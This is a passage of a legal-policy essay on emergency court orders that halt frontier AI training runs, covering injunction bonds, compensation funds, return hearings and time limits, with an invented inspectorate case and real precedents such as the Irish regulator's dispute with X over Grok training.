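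Without a bond, the developer usually recovers nothing for losses caused by the order. This rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1881 decision in *Russell v. Farley*, and the Court repeated it in 1983. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, followed it in *Buddy Systems Inc v. Exer-Genie Inc*. If there is a bond, the developer normally can't recover more than its amount unless it proves malicious prosecution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual 214. Injunctions*.

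If a judge sets the bond too low, the developer therefore bears any loss above it. In one of the Chicago Schedule A cases, a cosmetics company obtained a restraining order against Amazon sellers and posted a $10,000 bond. In February 2026, Judge Ellis awarded the wrongly restrained sellers the full $10,000 but no further damages or lawyers' fees (Illinois Lawyer Now, *Court Awards Full TRO Bond to Wrongfully Enjoined Defendants*, 2026).

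A party must also prove what it lost. Two weeks earlier, another judge of the same court agreed that a Chinese tool seller was entitled to damages after an order issued without notice had frozen its assets. But she could not reasonably estimate its lost profits from the evidence it had filed, according to Chicago IP Litigation's *Court Denies TRO Bond Damages Without Prejudice for Insufficient Proof* (2026). The seller could try again with better evidence. An AI developer could easily prove from its own records how many hours its chips sat idle, and price those hours using published chip rental prices. It would have much more trouble proving that a customer left because of a two-day delay.

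The developer may have to wait for its money, because it generally cannot claim on the bond until it has won a final judgment. The wait may be shorter if the inspectorate soon realises that the alarm was false and drops the case without the developer's consent, because courts generally treat that as a decision in the developer's favour.

### Who could post $67 million

In the invented case, a bond for a 14-day order would have to be about $67 million to cover idle machines alone. Courts have set much larger bonds. In 2006, a judge set a $400 million bond when stopping the drug company Apotex from selling a generic version of the blood thinner Plavix. Apotex had asked for $4 billion. Both companies were in court to argue about the amount, but the judge in the invented case has only the inspectorate's figures at 05:00.

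A fair starting amount for the security would be the number of chips multiplied by a published rental rate and the length of the order. The judge could invite the developer to ask for more the same morning. A surety is unlikely to issue a bond before dawn on a Saturday, so a private applicant would have to arrange one in advance. Otherwise, the judge might accept a written promise for the weekend, although a strict reading of Rule 65(c) requires the security before the order.

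The bond would cost $672,000 a year at an assumed premium of 1%. A large charity could perhaps raise that, but the surety might also require collateral worth most of the $67 million, which hardly any charity has. A rival AI company could provide it easily, so the private applicant best able to afford the bond may be the one that gains most from delaying the developer.

Public agencies often do not have to give security, and the United States and its agencies are exempt in federal court. If the inspectorate is a federal agency, it would not have to post the $67 million bond, but the developer could not recover its loss in the usual way. An international inspectorate would be exempt only if a statute exempted it.

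Federal courts disagree about when to excuse other applicants from posting a bond. *Otsuka America Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Hetero Labs Limited* (Bryson and Dyk, 2026) concerned an injunction that kept a generic drug off the market. The trial judge required no bond because he thought the generic company's possible loss was "speculative at best" and feared "a chilling effect on access to justice". The appeals court cancelled his decision on the bond on 1 July. It applied the law of the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania and has never excused a bond for an order that stops "commercial, money-making activities".

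That circuit does make exceptions where the respondent faces no financial loss, in some non-commercial cases, and in some suits that enforce public rights under federal health and welfare laws. Training a frontier model is commercial, so a nonprofit that sued there would probably need a bond even if it acted in the public interest. Crouch notes that other circuits leave the amount to the trial judge, who may set it at zero. An applicant may therefore be able to afford to seek a halt in one circuit but not in another.

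| Applicant | Security | What a wrongly halted developer could recover |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agency in federal court | None | Normally nothing |
| Nonprofit in federal court | Nearly always in the Third Circuit for a commercial halt; more flexible elsewhere | Up to the bond |
| Rival developer in federal court | A bond it can probably afford | Up to the bond |
| State of Florida in its own courts | None in some consumer protection suits | Possibly the full loss |
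| Private applicant in England | A promise to pay, sometimes with money behind it | The loss that the court orders the applicant to pay |
| Public authority enforcing the law in England | Often none | Often nothing |

The four nonprofits are suing in a California state court, where different rules apply. The state's code requires an applicant for a preliminary injunction to promise to cover the other side's loss, but a judge can waive this if the applicant is too poor to provide it.

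### Florida and the city that had to pay

Florida has gone further than the federal courts in making public bodies pay for mistaken injunctions. The city of Treasure Island obtained a temporary injunction to stop Provident, a rental agent, from offering short-term holiday lets. The judge refused Provident's request for a bond because the city had "unlimited resources" and Provident could sue it if the injunction was wrong. An appeals court later reversed the injunction because the city's code did not forbid the rentals.

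The city then argued that a state law capped what it owed at $100,000. Pariente (2001) rejected this for the Florida Supreme Court in *Provident Management Corporation v. City of Treasure Island*, holding that a public body that gets an injunction without a bond "in effect acts as its own surety" and owes the full loss. Pariente thought this was fair because the city could have waited for a full trial or asked for a bond to limit its liability.

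This could matter to Uthmeier's suit against OpenAI. EPIC, a privacy group, reports in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the suit relies partly on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. When the state seeks an injunction under that law, the judge cannot require a bond, according to the Florida Senate's *Injunctions sought by the state pursuant to statute shall issue without bond* (2024). That provision also dates from 2001.

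It is less clear whether OpenAI could recover its full loss from the state if such an order proved wrong. Florida could argue that the judge in *Provident* chose to excuse the city from a bond, whereas here the legislature made that choice. OpenAI would answer that Pariente required any limit on liability to be express, and this provision mentions only bonds. OpenAI probably has the better argument. If it is right, a mistaken halt to all its new models could cost Florida's taxpayers a very large sum.

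Florida's court rules also require no bond for an order made "solely to prevent physical injury or abuse of a natural person". Someone like Doe, who feared a stalker, might use this exception. It fits a halt to frontier training less well, because the dangers usually include cyberattacks and economic damage too.

### The English promise to pay

English courts normally require an *undertaking in damages*, which is the applicant's promise to the court to compensate the respondent if the court later decides the applicant should. The promise has no cap unless the court sets one. If the court doubts that the applicant could pay, it can ask for a deposit or bank guarantee to support the promise. A wealthy applicant can give the promise by telephone, which suits an emergency much better than buying a bond.

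An English court can also make the applicant promise to cover the losses of people who are not in the case, such as a hospital that loses its chatbot because of a badly worded order. Under a US order, the hospital could not claim on the bond, because Rule 65(c) protects only parties.

Public authorities that are enforcing the law often do not have to promise to cover the losses their orders cause. In *Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a financial regulator did not have to cover the losses of outsiders, such as banks, that its freezing order might affect. The court was concerned that a regulator with limited funds might otherwise be afraid to do its duty. That is a good reason not to make an inspectorate pay out of a small budget, but it does not justify making an innocent developer bear the loss instead of the public.

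Under UNCITRAL's model law on arbitration, an applicant who obtains a preliminary order is liable for the loss the order causes if the tribunal later decides that it should not have made the order. This liability applies regardless of any security the applicant gave.

### Should a poor applicant have to pay?

Some people who want to stop AI companies could never afford a bond of this size. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident describes asking a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state. A judge who required $67 million from such an applicant would in effect be denying the request without considering its merits. An employee who has seen a real danger may also be unable to afford the bond.

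A bond can also discourage applications that would benefit the public. Suppose a nonprofit knows what the inspectorate knows and asks for a two-day halt. It has a 90% chance of being wrong and owing $9.6 million, so its expected payment is $8.64 million. The halt might still be worthwhile for society if the possible disaster is big enough, but a sensible board would not apply, because the nonprofit would bear all the financial risk and receive almost none of the benefit.

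The argument for requiring a bond is that, without one, a developer that did nothing wrong bears the loss from a mistaken halt. Crouch adds that applicants who must risk their own money may think harder before seeking an order on thin evidence. This matters most when the developer is not there to expose a weak case. If applying cost nothing, people could ask for a halt whenever they felt uneasy about a new model.

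The same dispute has become political in the United States. Senator Grassley, concerned about injunctions against the federal government, argued in a letter to Attorney General Pam Bondi that bonds are legally required and protect defendants from harm. Law360's *DOJ Seeking Steep Costs To Make Challengers Think Twice* describes how the Justice Department has sought large bonds from people who challenge its policies, and notes that judges have had leeway to require no bond since the rule began in 1938. People who want low bonds for injunctions against AI companies may want high bonds for injunctions against a government they support, and vice versa.

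A judge should be able to reduce the bond for poor applicants, but that only moves the loss to the developer. It would be better to reduce the loss itself or find someone else to pay it.

### A shorter order or a public fund

Shortening the order is the simplest way to reduce the loss. The bond would be $9.6 million for two days, instead of $67 million, and $2.4 million for twelve hours. At the assumed 1% premium, the twelve-hour bond would cost $24,000 a year. Many organisations could pay that, though they would still need collateral and would owe the $2.4 million if they were wrong. Shortening the order helps less if the developer misses a launch date or faces a large fixed cost to restart.

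A public fund could cover the developer's remaining losses. When governments order animals slaughtered to stop an epidemic, they already compensate farmers for some of them, partly so that farmers will report sick animals early. An AI fund could likewise pay a developer for idle chips, at published rental rates, within days of a finding that its run was lawful. A developer that had broken the limit would get nothing. Developers that expected prompt payment would have less reason to fight a halt or hide a worrying log entry.

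The cost looks manageable. In the earlier example, twenty of the fifty alarms remained unexplained after telephone calls, and fifteen of those twenty were false. If the judge halted all twenty runs for two days each in a single year, the fund would pay $144 million for the fifteen false alarms. Ten clusters like the one in the invented case, running all year, use 8.76 billion accelerator-hours. A charge of about 1.6 cents per accelerator-hour, less than 1% of the assumed rent, would cover the payments. With twelve-hour halts, the charge would fall to about 0.4 cents.

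A fund may make the inspectorate careless, because other people would pay for its mistakes. Taking a tenth of each payment from the inspectorate's own budget would reduce that risk. A mistaken two-day halt would then cost it $960,000, which is enough for its managers to notice but probably not enough to stop them from acting on good evidence. Private applicants could also use the fund if a neutral lawyer or engineer first confirmed that their evidence concerned a specific run. They would have to repay the fund if they lied to the judge or hid what they knew.

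## The return hearing

A developer that thinks a halt is a mistake will want it lifted long before it considers compensation. To challenge the halt, its lawyers first need the order and everything the judge relied on when making it.

### What the developer receives

The order identifies the run and gives brief reasons, but the developer needs more than that to respond. Under Article 17C of UNCITRAL's model law on arbitration, the tribunal must send every party the application and all its other communications with the applicant, including the content of any oral discussions. If the same rule covered the 05:00 call, someone would have to record it or take a careful note. A remark on the call such as "we've seen this pattern before" may have persuaded the judge without appearing in any document.

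California's procedure in the early 1970s enforced a similar duty. The applicant had to deliver its complaint, sworn statements and legal argument at least two days before the return hearing, or the court had to end the order. The respondent could also have the hearing postponed once to prepare. Two days' notice would take up the whole of a 48-hour halt, so the inspectorate should send its papers with the order. It has no reason to delay, since it has just given the same papers to the judge.

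### Asking the judge to end the order early

The federal rule requires two days' notice for a request to lift the order. That is too long here, because two days from Saturday morning is Monday, when the halt ends anyway. The court can allow shorter notice, so the judge should write that into the order, perhaps setting it at two hours.

An early call is most useful for correcting simple mistakes. If the engineers could show by 10:00 on Saturday that the extract came from a rehearsal on a few dozen chips, the halt would last four hours and cost $800,000 at the assumed price, instead of $9.6 million.

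Under Rule 65(b), as printed in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the return hearing comes ahead of everything except older cases of the same kind, even if the developer does not ask. At the hearing, the applicant has to present its case for a longer order, and the developer does not have to prove that the judge was wrong on Saturday. If the applicant does not present its case, the court must end the restraining order.

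### Why an expired order cannot run on

In *Granny Goose Foods, Inc. v. Teamsters* (1974), a U.S. Supreme Court case, employers believed that a court order against a strike was still in force six months after they obtained it. They had asked a California court to stop the strike in May 1970. The union's lawyer learned of the request by telephone that day and argued at a hastily arranged hearing, but the court restrained the strike. The union moved the case to federal court and asked the judge there to lift the order, arguing only that federal courts had no power to stop such strikes. The judge refused on 4 June, and nobody asked for a preliminary injunction.

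The union went on strike again on 30 November. Two days later the judge found it in criminal contempt of the May order and imposed a $200,000 fine, most of which depended on how long the strike continued.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that the order had expired on 30 May, ten days after the case reached federal court, so the union had not disobeyed it. (The limit was ten days then and is 14 now.) The employers argued that the judge had in effect granted a longer injunction by refusing to lift the order. The Court disagreed because the employers had the burden of justifying an injunction and had never presented a case for one. A court that wants to replace a restraining order with a preliminary injunction must do so openly, with findings of fact and legal reasons.

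The employers also argued that the union had been able to make its case on the first day. The Court thought same-day notice was better than none but no substitute for a fair opportunity to prepare. A developer that joins the 05:00 call therefore keeps its right to a proper hearing. In the Court's words, an order issued without notice should last "just so long as is necessary to hold a hearing, and no longer".

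If the inspectorate persuades the judge on Saturday not to lift the halt, the halt still lasts only until the order expires. If the order ends at 06:00 on Monday and the judge has made no new one, the developer can restart the run without risking contempt. A developer unsure whether an order has expired should ask the judge. The union's lawyer had at least told the employers before the strike that the union considered the order no longer in force, and the Court saw this as evidence that any violation was not deliberate.

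### The time limits compared

| Order made without notice | When it ends | When the respondent can answer |
|---|---|---|
| US federal TRO | After 14 days at most, with one extension of up to 14 days for good cause, or longer if the respondent agrees | At the earliest possible time, or on two days' notice or less if the respondent asks |
| English injunction | Normally on the return date in the order, often a week or two later; the rules set no maximum | On the return date, or sooner if the respondent applies |
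| UNCITRAL preliminary order | After 20 days, though the tribunal can adopt its terms in a new measure once it has heard the respondent | At the earliest practicable time |
| SIAC protective preliminary order | After 14 days, or three if the applicant does not certify that it sent the papers | As early as practicable |
| ICC preliminary order | No stated limit | The arbitrator must immediately give it a reasonable opportunity |

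Allen & Gledhill's *ICC Arbitration Rules 2026 released* (2026) suggests that the ICC left out an expiry date to give arbitrators and parties maximum flexibility. A developer with idle chips would be better off with an expiry date. Although "immediately" is strict, nothing in the rules ends the order if the arbitrator is slow to rule after hearing the developer. A contract for AI work should add an hour at which a preliminary order lapses.

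The fixed limits are also long for a training run. Twenty days of idle chips would cost $96 million at the assumed price. These periods are maximums, so a judge or arbitrator can and should choose a shorter one.

### How soon is soon enough

The US Constitution sets no fixed deadline for a hearing after the government has acted. Two Supreme Court decisions about suspensions give the best guidance.

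On 22 June 1976 the harness-racing horse Be Alert finished second at Monticello Raceway in New York. A urine test after the race found a drug. The horse's trainer, John Barchi, denied knowing about it and passed two lie-detector tests, but a racing official suspended him for 15 days anyway. New York law entitled him to a hearing but set no date for it. The law also gave the racing board 30 days after the hearing to decide, and kept the suspension in force until then.

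In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend Barchi before a hearing if it had probable cause. An expert's statement was enough at that stage, "although untested and not beyond error". But a trainer could easily serve the full 15-day suspension before the state had to prove anything. The Court held that Barchi was entitled to a hearing that would begin and end "without appreciable delay", because it saw little or no reason for the state to delay.

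Nine years later, in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed a bank regulator more time. A grand jury had charged Mallen, the president of a small bank in Iowa, with making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC suspended him without a prior hearing. The law gave the agency 30 days after a request to hold a hearing and 60 more to decide. A unanimous U.S. Supreme Court held that even the full 90 days would usually be acceptable.

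The Court asked how much the delay would hurt the person, why the government needed the time, and how likely it was that the first decision was wrong. These questions apply a version of the *Mathews* test to the delay.

A developer would suffer far more from delay than Mallen did. Ninety days of idle chips would cost $432 million. The Court also thought that the suspension added little to the damage the criminal charge had already done to Mallen's reputation. News of an emergency halt, however, could be the first public sign of trouble at an AI company.

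The likelihood of a mistake also counts against a long wait. An independent grand jury had found probable cause against Mallen. In the invented case, nobody outside the inspectorate has done a comparable review of the accusation, and the inspectorate itself thinks it is probably false. A technical adviser who reads the extract before the 05:00 call would be a much weaker check than a grand jury.

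The inspectorate's best argument is that it needs time to get the answer right. The Court in *Mallen* warned against "overly hasty decisionmaking" and pointed out that even a suspended banker has an interest in a careful decision. A developer has the same interest, but it can choose for itself between a careful ruling next week and a quick one tomorrow.

A halted run is therefore much closer to *Barchi*. If the halt lasts 48 hours, the developer should get both a hearing and a ruling within that time. Otherwise it will have borne the whole loss before the inspectorate has to prove anything. Barchi had 16 days between learning of the test and starting his suspension, and he used them to give investigators his side. A developer halted without notice has no such opportunity, so a prompt hearing is more important. An order that only preserves logs and weights does the developer almost no harm,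 so a wait of up to 14 days for the hearing would probably be acceptable.

### Evidence the developer may not see

The inspectorate may want to withhold some evidence from the developer, but often the danger is that the evidence will become public. A test transcript in which the model explains how to make a pathogen should not be published, but the developer already has the model that wrote it. The judge can close the courtroom and seal the file. If the evidence includes a competitor's trade secrets, the judge can limit access to outside lawyers and experts who promise not to pass it on.

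Protecting a source is harder. The developer needs the log lines more than it needs the leaker's name, but the lines may show who had access. If the source's motives matter, the judge could question the source privately, using questions from the developer's lawyers.

Intelligence material is the hardest evidence to handle at a return hearing. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a presidential order that made a Chinese-owned company give up wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the company should have been able to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but did not extend this right to the classified evidence. An AI developer facing classified evidence might be able to answer only a small part of the case.

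The UK Supreme Court held in *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011) that English judges cannot use secret evidence against a party in an ordinary civil case unless Parliament allows it. In 2013, Parliament allowed it for national security material. A *special advocate*, a lawyer with security clearance, sees the evidence and argues for the excluded party, but generally cannot discuss the evidence with that party. This would work badly for a training log, because the lawyer would need an engineer to explain the entries. A court handling AI cases should give the special advocate an engineer with security clearance to consult.

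The developer should at least be told what the system allegedly did, when and in which job. Without those facts, its engineers cannot look for an innocent explanation. If the inspectorate cannot disclose this, the judge should let the halt lapse. A dangerous run might then restart because an agency wanted to protect a spy, but the judge could reduce that risk by keeping the cluster disconnected from the internet.

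### Evidence that nobody has tested

Experts may not have learned much by a hearing on Sunday. They can start testing the saved checkpoint on Saturday, but a day without alarming results is weak evidence that the model is safe.

In *Granny Goose*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that if the parties are not ready, the judge can rule on the request to lift the order and postpone the preliminary injunction to a later hearing, as long as that hearing falls within the time limit. Under this approach, the judge would decide on Sunday only whether the evidence justifies keeping the run stopped for a few more days. The judge would consider the test results at a second hearing within the 14 days.

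This could turn the Sunday hearing into a formality, with the judge repeating Saturday's decision because nobody has tested anything. The inspectorate should therefore have to show why the developer's explanation fails, rather than rely on the original extract alone. The judge can also let the run restart offline with an inspector watching. On the earlier assumptions, disconnecting the cluster for the remaining 12 days of a 14-day order would cost $1.2 million, compared with $57.6 million for a full halt.

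The developer holds nearly all the evidence, which complicates the burden of proof. The inspectorate has only a short extract, so the developer could win by staying silent. To prevent this, the judge can order the developer to produce the complete logs for the relevant hours by Saturday evening. If it refuses without a good reason, the judge can assume that the logs would have helped the inspectorate.

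Engineers' written statements may be enough for most points. In *Mallen*, the Court rejected the idea that every such hearing must include live witnesses. But if two engineers disagree about what a log entry means, the judge will learn more by having each side question the other's engineer for twenty minutes.

### Repeated extensions

A judge can turn a short order into a long one by renewing it repeatedly. On 22 June 1962 a federal judge issued a four-day restraining order against a strike at Pan American World Airways, then extended it to 6 July and again to 1 August. The extensions brought the total to 40 days, when the rule at the time allowed 20. The appeals court held that judges had no authority for "indefinite, successive extensions", according to OpenJurist's *Pan American World Airways Inc v. Flight Engineers' International Association*. It also let the union appeal against the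 extensions as if they were an injunction, though respondents usually cannot appeal against a restraining order.

An appeal may come too late to help. In a 2016 Fifth Circuit case, a trial court extended a restraining order by 14 days at a time so that another judge could hear evidence. The order expired on 15 June 2015, and the court did not grant a preliminary injunction until 30 November. By the time the appeals court considered the respondent's challenge to the extensions, the injunction had replaced the restraining order.

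That case also shows the opposite risk, since the applicant spent five and a half months without an order. A developer could finish most AI training runs in that time.

Courts can struggle to meet the deadline even in a fairly simple case. In xAI's challenge to Minnesota's law on fake nude images, the judge refused a TRO on 31 July 2026 and a preliminary injunction on 4 September, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. If the judge had granted a TRO on 31 July and extended it once, the order would have expired on 28 August, a week before the ruling. A court that cannot decide in time should end the halt or replace it with a less burdensome restriction, unless the developer agrees to wait.

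### A pause in place of a ruling

Developers sometimes agree to suspend the work. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises how X, Elon Musk's social media company, handles personal data across the EU. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the Grok AI models, and X agreed to suspend the processing. A 2018 law lets the DPC seek such an order when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) describes the application as the first use of that power.

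RTÉ's *Social media platform X to pause using European user data* reports that X's lawyers asked for more time at the hearing on 8 August. They called the proposed orders "draconian" and argued that Grok's training had used less than 0.001% of European users' public posts. Justice Leonie Reynolds was reluctant to wait. X had begun processing the posts in May but had not added a specific way to opt out until July, and a technical mistake had made it unavailable to some users. The judge would not postpone the case without a promise to the court, so X undertook to stop using the posts by 10:30 the next morning.

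On 4 September X made the promise permanent. According to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024), the promise covered posts from 7 May to 1 August, which X had already deleted. The judge closed the case with no further order. X had consistently denied breaking the law, and the court did not decide whether it had.

This was a good result for the people whose posts X was using. The DPC got most of the practical protection it wanted within a day, and a company that breaks a promise to a court can be held in contempt. But the promise was narrower than the DPC's complaint because it covered only the disputed posts. The DPC was also worried about the next version of Grok, which it believed X had trained on those posts, and xAI released Grok-2 five days after the hearing.

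The legal question also remained open. The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2024) asked the board of European data regulators for a general opinion on AI training, but it did not open an inquiry into whether the Grok training had been lawful until April 2025 (DPC, 2025). In November 2026 X again paused training at the DPC's request, this time on data about other people that came from X's AI agent, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). Several companies have since promised not to train on private messages, according to the DPC's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026). Such promises work quickly, but other developers learn less from them than they would from a judgment.

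A judge should usually accept a developer's offer to pause, since a pause prevents the feared harm without a finding against anyone. The developer should make the promise to the court, and the promise should also require it to keep the logs and give 72 hours' warning before restarting. The warning leaves time to hear both sides, so the inspectorate would no longer need an order without notice. The inspectorate should still be able to ask for a ruling on what the limit means, especially if the limit binds other developers.

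Making a pause a condition of more time, as Reynolds did, is harder on a developer that had no warning. X lost the use of some posts but could keep its platform running. A developer that needs three days to prepare would lose $14.4 million of computing if it had to pause. The judge should let it choose to run offline while it prepares, which would cost less.

### From Saturday morning to the ruling

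The timetable below assumes the inspectorate convinced the judge that warning the developer would be dangerous. It uses the order drafted earlier, which ends at 06:00 on Monday.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Saturday 02:00 | The inspectorate receives the log extract |
| 02:15–04:45 | Its staff check the extract and write a sworn statement; the court's technical adviser reads both |
| 05:00 | The judge hears the inspectorate alone and records the call |
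| 05:20 | The judge signs the order; the inspectorate reads it to the developer's duty manager and emails it to the company's lawyers with the evidence and the adviser's note |
| 06:00 | The engineers have saved a checkpoint and stopped the run |
| 08:00 | The developer receives the recording of the call |
| 10:00 | The developer can ask the judge to lift or narrow the order; the judge confirms the time of the hearing |
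| 20:00 | The developer hands over the complete logs for the relevant hours and its engineers' statements |
| Sunday 10:00 | The inspectorate replies, and the two sides' experts list what they still disagree about |
| 16:00 | Return hearing by video, with the inspectorate presenting its case first |
| 22:00 | The judge rules, with written findings if the halt is to continue |
| Monday 06:00 | The order lapses if the judge has made no new one |

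A developer that wins on Sunday night will have lost 40 hours, or about $8 million of computing. If the judge cannot sit until the courthouse opens on Monday, she has to extend the order before 06:00 and record her reasons. An extension to noon would cost the developer another $1.2 million.

The draft order is flawed because its ending time applies to every paragraph, including the one that protects the logs and the checkpoint. If the judge fell ill on Sunday, the developer could restart the run on Monday, and no order would require it to keep the evidence. The judge should put those protections in a separate order that lasts the full 14 days, until 20 February.

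If the inspectorate wins on Sunday, the new order should last only until the second hearing, which should take place by the same date. A preliminary injunction would normally last until trial, perhaps a year away, and few developers would keep a cluster idle that long to finish one run. The ruling at the second hearing may therefore settle the dispute in practice, so the judge should expect much better evidence than the inspectorate had at 05:00 on Saturday.
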